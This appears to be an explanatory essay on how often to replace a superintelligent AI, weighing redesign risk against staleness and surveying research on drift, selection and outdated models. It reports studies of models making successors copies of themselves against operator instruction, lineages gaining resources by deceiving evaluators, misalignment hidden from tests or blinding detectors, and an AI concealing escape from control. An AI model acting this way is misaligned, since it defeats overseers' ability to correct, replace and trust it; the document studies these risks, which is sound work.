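# How often to redesign a superintelligent AI: fewer successors or one ageing system

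## What is the choice between redesigning an AI and keeping it?

A superintelligent AI is a machine that outperforms the best human experts in virtually every field, and none exists yet. Suppose people build one that works for humanity as a whole, and they want it to keep doing so for several centuries. From time to time they will have to decide whether to keep the system they have or replace it with a newly designed one. Each replacement is a risk because the new system's goals may differ slightly from what its makers asked for. Keeping an old system carries a different risk, because the world changes while the system stays the same, and it will eventually face situations that nobody prepared it for. Few writers have considered how to choose the time between replacements, although much research is relevant to one risk or the other.

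The AI in this scenario is *corrigible*, meaning that it lets the humans in charge correct it, change it, shut it down or replace it. It also designs its replacement, or does most of the work, because human engineers would have little to add. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the end point of the trend towards AI doing this work as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

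On the AI Alignment Forum, a research discussion site, *Successor alignment* by elifland and niplav defines successor alignment as the problem AIs must solve to build more capable successors aligned to themselves. That definition makes the designing AI the standard. If that AI has already strayed a little from its instructions, solving the problem perfectly will pass the deviation on intact. This is why a new system needs an *overseer*, a person or trusted AI that checks it before anyone relies on it.

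### Terms

A *redesign* replaces an AI with a newly built or trained system, as when OpenAI withdraws its GPT-5 model and directs customers to GPT-6.1 Sol. The new system, here GPT-6.1 Sol, is the *successor*, and each successor begins a new generation. The *replacement interval*, written T, is the number of years between redesigns.

*Drift* is change in an AI's dispositions, away from what its makers intended, that accumulates over redesigns or updates. For example, a line of systems has drifted if the first generation reports every doubt to its overseers, the third reports only the doubts it judges important, and the sixth reports almost none, even if no single step looked alarming. The *per-redesign risk*, p, is the probability that one redesign leads to permanent loss of control. At p = 0.001, one redesign in a thousand would lead to that loss.

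Keeping an AI can lead to *staleness*, a mismatch between a system fixed at one date and the world it works in later. Current models are already slightly stale when released. TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 18 May 2026 and its release date as 17 November, six months later. Staleness is the form of *distribution shift* caused by time. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it now meets. It can affect even a brand-new system, for example when a hospital uses a medical AI on children after it learned only from adult patients.

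*Capability lag* is how far a system in use falls behind what a newly built one could do. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, then eleven weeks old, on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

The *hazard rate*, h(a), is the chance per year that a system of age a fails catastrophically, given that it has not failed yet. Engineers use the same quantity for machines, and actuaries use it for people. If h(30) is 0.2%, then out of a thousand systems that had reached age 30 without failing, about two would fail in the following year.

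### Keeping, updating, retraining, replacing

There are two intermediate measures between leaving a system alone and replacing it, and confusing them leads to miscounting the redesigns. The differences concern the system's *weights*, the very large set of numbers that make up a present-day AI model, which its developers set by training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to compress the information in text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. So a good part of how an AI tends to behave comes from reinforcement learning, which developers can repeat or extend without starting from scratch.

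Keeping an AI means leaving its weights unchanged, though the infrastructure that runs it may still improve. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* records that in February 2026 the company made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster with the same weights.

Updating a system's knowledge also leaves its weights unchanged, but gives it new information to work from. A common example is web search, which lets a model whose training ended in May look up what happened in October. The model still interprets what it finds using habits of judgement it acquired in training, and updating its knowledge does not correct those habits if they are outdated.

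Retraining changes the weights of an existing model. OpenAI has sold a form of this called fine-tuning, in which customers train a finished model further for their own purposes. OpenAI retires the fine-tuned versions together with the underlying model, sensibly treating them as the same generation. But retraining can alter dispositions as well as skills. A system could therefore drift far from its original dispositions without being redesigned, and a rule that limited only redesigns would not prevent this.

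Replacing an AI means training a new set of weights, often with a new design around them. The old system may contribute data, methods and tests, but its makers must recreate everything they liked about its character in the new system and check it again.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an AI has been redesigned or kept, because its name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. For example, OpenAI lets developers use the label "chat-latest" for whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. According to the dates in its changelog, the company introduced the label on 5 May 2026 and had changed the model behind it four times by 7 October. A customer who sees only the label cannot tell whether a change is further training or a new design, so any limit on redesigns would need a test that doesn't rely on the name.

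### Step risks and state risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between state risks and step risks in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the distinction fits this choice closely. It is explained in *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. The standard example is an asteroid impact. Unless someone can deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *step risk* comes from moving into a new condition. It arises when the transition begins, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

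The entry names AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk, with the arrival of advanced AI as a single passage that humanity makes once. In the scenario here the passage repeats. Each redesign is a step and costs p. Each year of continued service is time spent in a state and costs h(a). Since humanity has to survive both, the two must be added, provided that they count the same kind of outcome, a failure that nobody can undo. As long as the numbers are small, the risk of one generation is close to

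p + h(0) + h(1) + … + h(T − 1).

As an invented example, if p is 1% and the hazard rate averages 0.05% a year over twenty years of service, redesign and service each contribute 1%, for a total risk of about 2% per generation. Halving the interval to ten years would halve the service risk per generation, but over a century humanity would face the 1% redesign risk ten times instead of five, and the risks compound across generations.

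A safety argument for replacing a working system must show that the hazard rate h(a) rises with age, or that successors are better built than their predecessors. If the hazard rate were the same in a system's hundredth year as in its first, and successors were no better built, a successor would carry the same yearly risk as the system it replaced, and the safest policy would be never to redesign. Asteroid risk stays much the same from year to year, so in this respect it is a poor model for an ageing AI.

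An inference in the EA Forum entry does not settle the choice in favour of keeping an AI, although it may appear to. Most of the danger to humanity seems to lie in transitions, because natural dangers are mostly state risks, human-made dangers are mostly step risks, and human-made dangers account for by far the larger share of the total. But the evidence that state risk is low comes from natural dangers such as asteroids, which our species has a long record of surviving. An old superintelligence in charge of important affairs would be a human-made state, and we have no record of surviving one.

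### The two extremes

At one end, humanity brings in a new generation as fast as its AI can design one. Every known defect is corrected in the next model, and capability lag stays near zero. This would be the best policy if p were zero, but with any p above zero, each redesign adds risk. Haste may also raise p, since overseers will find less if they have weeks to examine a successor instead of years.

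At the other extreme, humanity builds one system and keeps it forever, so it takes the risk of design only once. This may be possible, since *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI could make it feasible to preserve a set of values for millions of years. But any flaw the first designers missed stays in place unless someone can repair it without a redesign, and the system keeps falling further behind what others learn to build.

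Between the extremes lies every other value of T, from a few months to several human lifetimes.

### The pace in 2026

Developers today release successors near the fast end of the range. OpenAI released GPT-5 to developers on 7 August 2025, followed by GPT-5.1 in November, GPT-5.2 in December, GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Rojas reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. These eight releases span 467 days and came 67 days apart on average, with gaps of four to fourteen weeks.

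Anthropic seems to release models at a similar pace. Its *Model deprecations* commits the company not to retire Claude Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027 and Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027. If each model is guaranteed the same time in service, they were released twelve and ten weeks apart. The version numbers don't show whether any of these releases is an earlier model trained further. If some are, redesigns are less frequent than releases.

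Old models stay in service for much longer than the time between new ones. The table below shows each model's time in service, from the date in its official name, or from its release if the name has no date, to the day it left or will leave general service.

| Model | Dated | Leaves service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
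| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 | 15 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 |

Generations of models therefore overlap. By the time GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026, OpenAI will have released seven newer flagship models while GPT-5 was still running. A model can fall far behind while it is still in service. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks in March 2024 that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take a person twelve hours.

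Both companies present retirement as a consequence of launching safer and more capable models. Anthropic adds that it needs the computing capacity for new releases, and its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models publicly available. Anthropic preserves the weights of the models it retires, so it could in principle go back to one if its successor turned out badly. A superintelligence that had escaped human control might prevent this. None of these reasons for retirement implies that two months between models, or sixteen months in service, is the safest interval.

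AI already does a large part of the work on its own successors, though how large depends on the measure. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. An automated Claude reviewer now also checks proposed changes for defects, so AI has begun to share the overseer's job too. For the broader measure of directing research, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Reuters, 2026) reports the company's own figure that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. None of that work was fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*. People still choose most of the goals, but their advantage in doing so is shrinking. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when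 one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. Since the company picked moments when the human had gone wrong, the rise between the two models is more informative than either score.

This help seems to be shortening the cycle. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, spent eleven weeks examining the question at Anthropic. Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), reports that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that about 80% of the speed-up is tentatively attributed to AI assistance. Depending on the method, the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of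 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Progress has also sped up on a separate measure, a combined index of AI ability from the research group Epoch AI. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before.

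If the trend continues into the age of superintelligence, developers will redesign their systems at very short intervals by default, whether or not that is safe. Which rate of redesign gives the least total risk, counting both p and h(a), is a matter of calculation and evidence. Who could enforce a limit on that rate is a political question. A developer that redesigns sooner than its rivals gets the more capable system. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed common limits on development, as Kaplan reports, but a limit on redesign would have to hold for centuries.

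## How does risk build up over a series of redesigns?

The simplest way to model a series of redesigns is to assume that each one carries the same risk p of permanent loss of control, whatever happened in the ones before. Humanity then gets through one redesign with probability 1 − p, through two with probability (1 − p)², and through n with probability

(1 − p)^n.

The half-life of control is the number of generations after which this probability has fallen to one half. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms of both sides gives

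n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p),

a formula that Engels and colleagues (2025) also state in their work on AIs that oversee stronger AIs. At p = 1% the half-life is 69 generations. If humanity redesigns its AI every year, that is 69 years. If it does so every 20 years, it is about 1,380 years.

The table below shows the chance of keeping control through every redesign over 500 years. The values of p are invented, since nobody has measured it for a superintelligence.

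| Replacement interval | Redesigns | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 500 | 61% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| 5 years | 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 20 years | 25 | 98% | 78% | 28% |
| 50 years | 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |

These figures leave out the hazard of running old systems, so they can't show on their own which interval is best. When p is small, the chance of keeping control depends almost entirely on n times p, so halving the number of redesigns helps about as much as halving the risk of each. For example, a hundred redesigns at 1% risk each and a thousand at 0.1% both leave a 37% chance of keeping control.

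*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to gradual losses. A system that loses 1% of its remaining safety in each generation has lost about 40% after fifty generations, and the paper treats this compounding as universal. But the calculation depends on knowing the rate of loss and on later generations never repairing the damage.

### When nobody knows the risk

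Suppose the risk per redesign, p, is equally likely to be 0 or 2%. The chance of surviving 100 redesigns is 100% if p is 0 and 13% if p is 2%, which averages to about 57%. If p were known to be 1%, the same average risk, the chance would be about 37%. The gap grows with the number of redesigns. After 500, the chance of survival is 50% in the uncertain case and 0.7% in the certain one.

This kind of uncertainty is realistic because the risks of different redesigns have common causes. If the overseers' method of checking successors works for one, it will probably work for the others, and any kind of flaw it can't detect could go unnoticed in all of them.

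A limit on redesigns helps less when p is uncertain in this way. Cutting 100 redesigns to 25 raises the chance of survival from 57% to 80%, whereas if p were known to be 1%, the same cut would raise it from 37% to 78%. The limit helps only if p is 2%, and humanity would have to adopt it without knowing whether it is.

Experience could partly settle the matter. After 100 redesigns without a loss of control, the probability that p is 0 has risen from 50% to 88%, and the estimated risk of the next redesign has fallen from 1% to about 0.23%. This inference works only if people would notice a loss of control, because an AI that had escaped their control and hidden it would produce the same record.

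### Three patterns of drift

The half-life formula also treats every redesign as a separate risk, in which either humanity loses control or nothing goes wrong at all. With drift, a successor can be slightly off but still safe, and can pass the error on to its own successor. To compare the possibilities, suppose that each redesign adds an error of 1 invented unit to the system's dispositions, and that humanity loses control if the total reaches 10.

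In the first pattern, every error points the same way. Overseers might, for instance, slightly prefer candidates that report fewer doubts, so that each generation reports a little less than the last. Each redesign adds one unit of error, so the error after n generations is n, and humanity loses control at the tenth redesign. How long that takes depends only on the replacement interval. Ten redesigns take ten years at one a year and 200 years at one every 20 years.

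In the second case, each error is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and is independent of earlier errors, so many of them cancel. The variances of independent errors add up, so the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the starting point, grows with the square root of the number of generations. It reaches 10 after 100 generations, which is also the average time a lineage takes to first get that far. Once a lineage has survived a few dozen generations, its chance of reaching the limit settles at about 1.2% per generation, so the half-life formula then describes its risk fairly well.

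In the third case, each generation removes 10% of the error it inherits before adding its own random error. The correction grows with the total error while new errors stay the same size, so the standard deviation of the total levels off. If s is that final standard deviation, s² = 0.81s² + 1, which gives s = 2.3. If each new error is exactly +1 or −1, the total can never reach 10, even if they all have the same sign.

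| Error after | 10 generations | 25 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady push | 10 | 25 | 100 | 500 |
| Random errors (standard deviation) | 3.2 | 5 | 10 | 22 |
| Random errors, 10% corrected (standard deviation) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Steady push, 10% corrected | 6.5 | 9.3 | just under 10 | just under 10 |

Limiting the number of generations matters much less when later generations correct errors. If errors are random and later generations correct them, a lineage is about as far off course after 25 redesigns as after 500. Correction is less reliable against a steady push (last row), because the total error climbs towards the size of the push divided by the rate of correction. Here that limit is 1 / 0.1 = 10, which happens to equal the tolerance. If each generation corrected only 5% of the accumulated error, the total would pass 10 in the 14th generation.

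The correction has to come from something that doesn't drift with the lineage, such as a preserved original that overseers compare with each successor. If they compare each successor only with its immediate predecessor, small errors pass every time and nothing corrects the accumulated drift. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) applies a version of this idea within a single model. The method keeps the small part of the network responsible for safe behaviour close to its earlier state while the model trains itself to do better at tasks. This preserved more of the model's safety with minimal loss of ability.

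### Does an AI drift towards misalignment by itself?

A lineage is in most danger if something keeps pushing it in the same direction. In a 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider whether modification alone could have this effect. Their Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an AI that starts out aligned with its makers' intentions will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if the makers keep selecting for alignment with fixed, unreliable tests.

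One argument that risk builds up over a series of redesigns uses an analogy from thermodynamics. A warm pot in a cold room is in an unusual state, because there are far more ways for heat to be spread around the room than concentrated in the pot, so random motion cools it. An aligned AI is also in an unusual state, and haphazard changes would tend to make it less aligned. A burner can keep the pot warm until the gas runs out. Developers who select for alignment act as the burner, and their means of selecting may run out too. When they train a language model for too long against a fixed automatic scorer, it learns to exploit the scorer's flaws, for example by using high-scoring words such as "wedding". Drift might similarly lead to AIs that pass a fixed set of alignment tests only because the tests are flawed.

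Clymer and colleagues then raise an objection to their own argument. Developers correct the misalignment they can see, so only hidden misalignment lasts. But an AI that has the wrong goals and fools every test is also in a very unusual state. Drift would favour that state over alignment only if there were many more ways to be covertly misaligned than to be aligned, and Clymer and colleagues know of no experiment that has tested this. A reader commenting under the post adds that breaking a model's later training would more likely return it to its earlier behaviour, which would be incoherent at worst, than give it coherent bad goals.

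In a simulation of 10,000 agents, each with its own probability of drifting and its own chance of being detectable afterwards, the aligned share fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Selection removes the agents that drift quickly, and the average time a surviving agent takes to drift grows in proportion to the number of steps so far. The rate of loss at step n is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the total loss grows as a logarithm. If the aligned share fell five percentage points over the first ten steps, it would fall another five over the next ninety and five more over the next nine hundred. Cutting 500 steps to 25 would then only halve the loss, from about 13.5 points to 7.

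This slowdown depends on the starting population including some AIs that drift very slowly. When the simulation started with fewer of them, more misalignment built up and became undetectable before the rate levelled off. The slowdown also depends on having a population to select from, which a single superintelligence with one successor at a time does not provide unless the overseers order many candidates and keep the best.

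A second simulation, with only four parameters, produced a more worrying result. Each time training corrected the model, it also made the misalignment detector slightly less reliable, so the detector kept showing good alignment while true alignment fell. Alignment held up when the penalty for blinding the detector was large enough. A real model might face such a penalty if the detector relied on the same internal machinery that the model needs for its work.

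The evidence from real models is mixed. Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned two models and tested them on email scenarios in which obeying the law or being honest conflicted with the AI's own survival. LLaMA-70B hardly drifted. The misalignment of gpt-4o-mini rose and then fell again, which doesn't fit the hypothesis, and they could not explain why the two models differed. They also point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose written reasoning looks mostly benign even though nobody trained it to be harmless or honest. They guess that the hypothesis will turn out to be wrong, or that drift will be too slow to matter because developers will keep finding better tests. But they acknowledge that the hypothesis could fit more powerful systems better than current ones.

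### What selection rewards

Even if random modification has no preferred direction, people can introduce one by choosing which designs to continue. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) adapts the mathematics of natural selection to this case. In the model, AI programs form a branching tree, and each program proposes possible successors with certain probabilities. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power humans decide to give its descendants.

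Selection doesn't guarantee that AIs will get better over the generations if they redesign themselves completely each time. In biology, the average fitness of a population rises if there is variation and no mutation, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem, but this doesn't carry over to such AIs. Harris gives a simple counterexample in which each program has exactly one successor. Selection then has no alternatives to act on, so fitness can follow any course, including a steady decline to zero. A single superintelligence that hands over to a single successor is in the same position.

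The result changes if every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which from then on makes only exact copies. As long as fitness has an upper limit, Harris proves that average fitness then converges to the highest level that any program in the tree can reach. Once a good design appears, some of its descendants preserve it unchanged and outgrow less fit designs. In the long run, almost the whole population consists of locked copies, which have stopped redesigning themselves. A weaker condition, a fixed chance that a successor is at least as fit as its parent, guarantees a minimum rate of long-run growth but allows average fitness to fluctuate indefinitely.

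Real models may well try to copy themselves if they get the chance. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models could influence how their successors were built. Models without special training handed the successor to the human operator 96% of the time. Some models trained to identify with something a successor could carry on made the successor a continuation of themselves about half the time, against the operator's instruction. Locking in a design this way would preserve it by defeating corrigibility, the operator's ability to correct the system.

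Locking also preserves whatever brought a program its resources, including deception. Suppose humans allocate computing power by judging how useful an AI seems, so that fitness is the sum of real ability and skill at fooling the judges. Harris shows that under locking, both skills converge to their maximum if they evolve independently. Even a small advantage from deception can grow large over enough generations. In an invented example, two lineages start out equally large and equally able, but one gains 2% more computing power per generation by flattering its evaluators. That lineage has 62% of their combined computing power after 25 generations and 88% after 100. Because the advantage builds up steadily, fewer rounds of selection would limit it.

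Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement. AIs might still find ways to cheat on the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular. This is hard to do for a superintelligence that must stay corrigible, because an automatic test can check whether a program sorts a list correctly but can't easily check whether the AI would accept being shut down thirty years from now. Some of the choice will therefore rest on the overseers' impressions. As Harris says, the model is very simplified. Its AIs don't communicate, react to how humans behave or merge their designs.

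*Interactive Alignment* (2026) studies selection among interacting AIs in a simulated economy, where agents decide how to divide resources between agents and humans. When a population that starts out uniformly altruistic is free to drift, selfish variants that give less to humans quickly displace the simple altruists. This is a reason to worry about many competing lineages, but it applies less to a single AI with no rivals.

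### Measurements over many generations

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured drift in a small open model, Qwen3-8B, as it repeatedly improved its answers to 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. Over up to 20 cycles, their drift index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 in each of the three areas, below the alarm threshold of 0.44 they had set from trial runs. The drift index rose early and levelled off after three to five cycles, which looks like the corrected pattern.

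The index measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. Changes in meaning count for 38% of it, changes in the statistical distribution of answers for 29%, changes in format for 21% and changes in vocabulary for 12%. It doesn't measure whether the outputs are good, so a model that became more honest would register as drifting, while one that was deceptive from the start and stayed that way would score close to zero. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the starting point. Each of their cycles puts feedback on the last answer into a new prompt without training a new model, so the cycles aren't generations in the sense used here.

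The scores are also low partly because the procedure stopped work on any task whose index passed the threshold, and there was no comparison run without safeguards. The paper gives the share of tasks that settled down within the limit as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, and its count of 173 out of 189 matches the higher figure. An appendix derives linear, square-root and bounded growth of drift under different conditions, much like the three patterns above. The square-root case doesn't follow from the proof as sketched, because the proof adds up the absolute sizes of the changes, so changes in opposite directions can't cancel.

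Newer experiments train a series of models, and they suggest that the growth of a trait depends heavily on which model each generation starts from. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and misalignment, and trained each generation on the outputs of the one before. When every generation started from the original model, the trait usually stayed level or faded. In one set of 270 trials that trained on free-form documents, it grew stronger in only 12. Traits grew reliably when each generation instead inherited its predecessor's weights and was trained to prefer the predecessor's answers to the original model's. In some runs they became extreme, and the models often remained coherent enough to seem normal. Restarting each generation from the original model removed nearly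 all of this growth.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) found a similar difference for knowledge. Over ten generations trained on 30% fresh data, lineages that restarted levelled off, while lineages that inherited weights kept getting worse. But in a test with a fixed set of facts, the inheriting lineages learned more, because each generation added facts from its training data to those it had inherited.

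Inherited weights can also push successive models steadily in a direction nobody intended. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, had models answer 20 harmful requests with a harmless phrase such as "Excellent" attached, and then trained them to answer the same way without the phrase. Each updated model became the teacher for the next round. The models refused all 20 requests at the start. By the end, compliance with a separate set of harmful requests had risen from 26% to 94% in one model and from 31% to 97% in another. Larger models deteriorated more. Training on harmless requests also had this effect when an algorithm had picked them for the purpose, but not when they were chosen at random. An overseer who repeated an ordinary safety test between rounds would have caught the change, so this push was strong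 but easy to correct.

In the terms used earlier, inheriting weights is retraining, and starting afresh is closer to a redesign. These results therefore suggest that models could drift further over a long series of retrainings than over a series of redesigns, and that limiting only redesigns might make things worse if developers retrained more in response. But every restart in the experiments used the same original model as a fixed starting point. A superintelligence's successor would have a new design, and much of its training data and many of its tests would come from the AI it replaces.

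Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, show how an inherited trait can escape notice. They trained a model to prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers alone. They repeated this for ten generations in three lineages. The first model mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the next generation in 56% of answers, and the tenth in 21%, and the decline slowed over time. When the researchers removed the standard instructions that precede a conversation, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but they could still detect the trait in the model's internal activity. Adding the same internal pattern to an untouched model made it mention owls in about a fifth of its answers.

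So a behavioural test that finds no sign of a trait doesn't prove that the trait is gone. The internal measurement required access to the models in which the trait originated, which is another use for preserved originals. Vo and colleagues picked two of the three lineages because the first models in those lineages produced plenty of usable data, so the exact rates may not hold in general.

Fading helps only when the trait is unwanted. If corrigibility passed to each successor solely through its predecessor's outputs, and faded as the preference for owls did, it would be mostly gone after ten redesigns. Overseers would have to train every successor to be corrigible.

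*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found that cooperation fell across successive generations of OpenAI's models and rose across Google's. There is no sign of a single pressure moving all developers' models the same way, though each company's methods could still push its own models in one direction for years. Neither company is known to have aimed for a particular level of cooperation, so the shifts may not be departures from what they intended.

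*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the evidence so far covers only limited sequences of updates and doesn't show what happens over longer ones. Roe and colleagues followed some of their lineages for twenty generations. That many generations would take four centuries with a redesign every 20 years, but less than four years at OpenAI's recent rate of one release every 67 days.

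## What happens to an unchanged system as the world changes?

With a redesign every 20 years, each AI has to work for two decades with its original weights. Weights don't wear out as machine parts do. If nobody changes them, the system will respond to a given input in its hundredth year just as it did in its first. Its hazard rate h(a) can still rise with age, because people will bring it different problems and answers that were once right may become wrong.

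Looking things up can fill gaps in the system's knowledge, but it won't correct a slightly wrong idea of obedience that the system learned in training.

### Facts that expire

In Germany, a tenant who objected to a landlord's notice on grounds of hardship used to have to send a signed letter. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. A model trained before the change will tend to treat the tenant's email as invalid.

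*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) presents 312 questions based on six German statutes. Without outside sources, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did badly on questions that depended on amendments that came into force after their training data ended. Scores improved substantially when software worked out the date of the events in the question and gave the model only the law in force on that day.

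Ordinary web search helped less reliably, and models using it tended to apply current law to old events. For example, until a change in August 2017, German police needed a judge's order to take blood from a suspected drunk driver if a judge was available, so a question about a blood test in March of that year requires the older rule. A system that can look things up must still determine which information applies.

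Prior and colleagues cite earlier work in which eight models did much worse on medical questions whose accepted answer had changed. The models often gave the outdated answer because most of the literature in their training data supported it. An AI left unchanged for years would have this problem in every field where accepted answers had changed since its training, and it would rely more on outside sources each year.

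An old AI's reliance on what it reads is itself a weakness. In one experiment, researchers added false publication dates to passages without otherwise changing them, and language models ranked passages with later dates higher. Anyone who controlled what an old AI read could exploit such a preference.

### Do skills decay too?

Models often score worse on test questions published after their training cutoff, the date their training data ends. This drop isn't always evidence of ageing, because it can disappear when someone rewords the questions. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers that appeared over 26 months. They gave the questions to eight models whose cutoffs fell within that period. On average, accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers that appeared after a model's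 cutoff than on questions from earlier papers.

The researchers then blanked out words in the papers' abstracts and asked models to fill them in. This time accuracy fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 5.3 points in the six models they graded for correct answers. Rewording the problems also removed the drop on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems on which earlier researchers had reported clear decay.

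The likely explanation is that models remember some of the older texts, which helps them fill in blanks in abstracts they have seen but not in those published after their training cutoff. If so, part of the apparent decay comes from losing the help of memory, and the models' ability to reason about new material hasn't declined.

This is encouraging for a system meant to serve for decades, but it covers only about two years, and mathematics is a favourable subject because theorems stay true. However, Prior and colleagues report that newer models often declined faster than older ones on FreshBench, a benchmark built from dated papers, news and encyclopedia edits.

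### A model with century-old knowledge

Nobody has run an AI for a hundred years, but researchers have built models trained only on text written up to about a century ago. The best known is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Its design is modern, so it can show the effects of outdated knowledge but not those of an outdated design.

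They also built a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation, but trained it on text from today's web. Talkie scored lower on standard tests, on average. Removing the questions anachronistic for 1930 roughly halved the gap, and talkie did about as well as its twin at core language understanding and arithmetic.

The other half of the gap may have little to do with age. The old texts existed only on paper, and the software that transcribed them made many mistakes, such as "Emerald Cit4" in *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. In controlled experiments, a model trained on such transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The old texts also cover a different mix of subjects.

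Leakage of later text into the training data has the opposite effect, making the model seem less out of date than it should. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and name New Deal laws. The full-sized model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured how much such models know about later history. The chat version of talkie could say something correct and substantial about 53% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it, so the leakage seems small, at least for major events. They also found leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM. They traced one, about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a library catalogue that dated a periodical by the year of its first volume. They warn that later social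 values could leak in the same way and would be much harder to detect.

Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger successor to talkie, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, in summer 2026, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still listed talkie among the largest models of its kind. The evidence therefore comes from a system far weaker than today's best models. A superintelligence might work out much more of what it had missed.

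### Language and values that move on

Unfamiliar wording can make a model perform worse even when the subject is familiar. Luo and colleagues showed this with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They selected scenes about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern AI rewrite some of them in the prose of about 1800. The score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Two historical models gained about four points each, while the score of another model, talkie, hardly changed. A long-serving AI would face the reverse problem, as the language of the people instructing it gradually moved away from the language it learned.

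An old model sometimes misreads a phrase without any sign that it has done so. While preparing a study of moral views, Yakura and colleagues found that talkie took "for a woman to end a pregnancy" to mean giving birth, so they had to add the word "deliberately". A dictionary of new meanings would help only if something prompted the system to consult it, and here the old reading made sense. An AI could misunderstand an order from its overseers in the same way, and they might notice only after it had acted.

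The same study compared the moral verdicts of talkie and GPT-5.5 on twelve practices, including contraception, capital punishment and paid work by married women. The two models gave opposite verdicts on ten. For example, talkie called hitting a misbehaving child justifiable "because it prevents him from doing worse".

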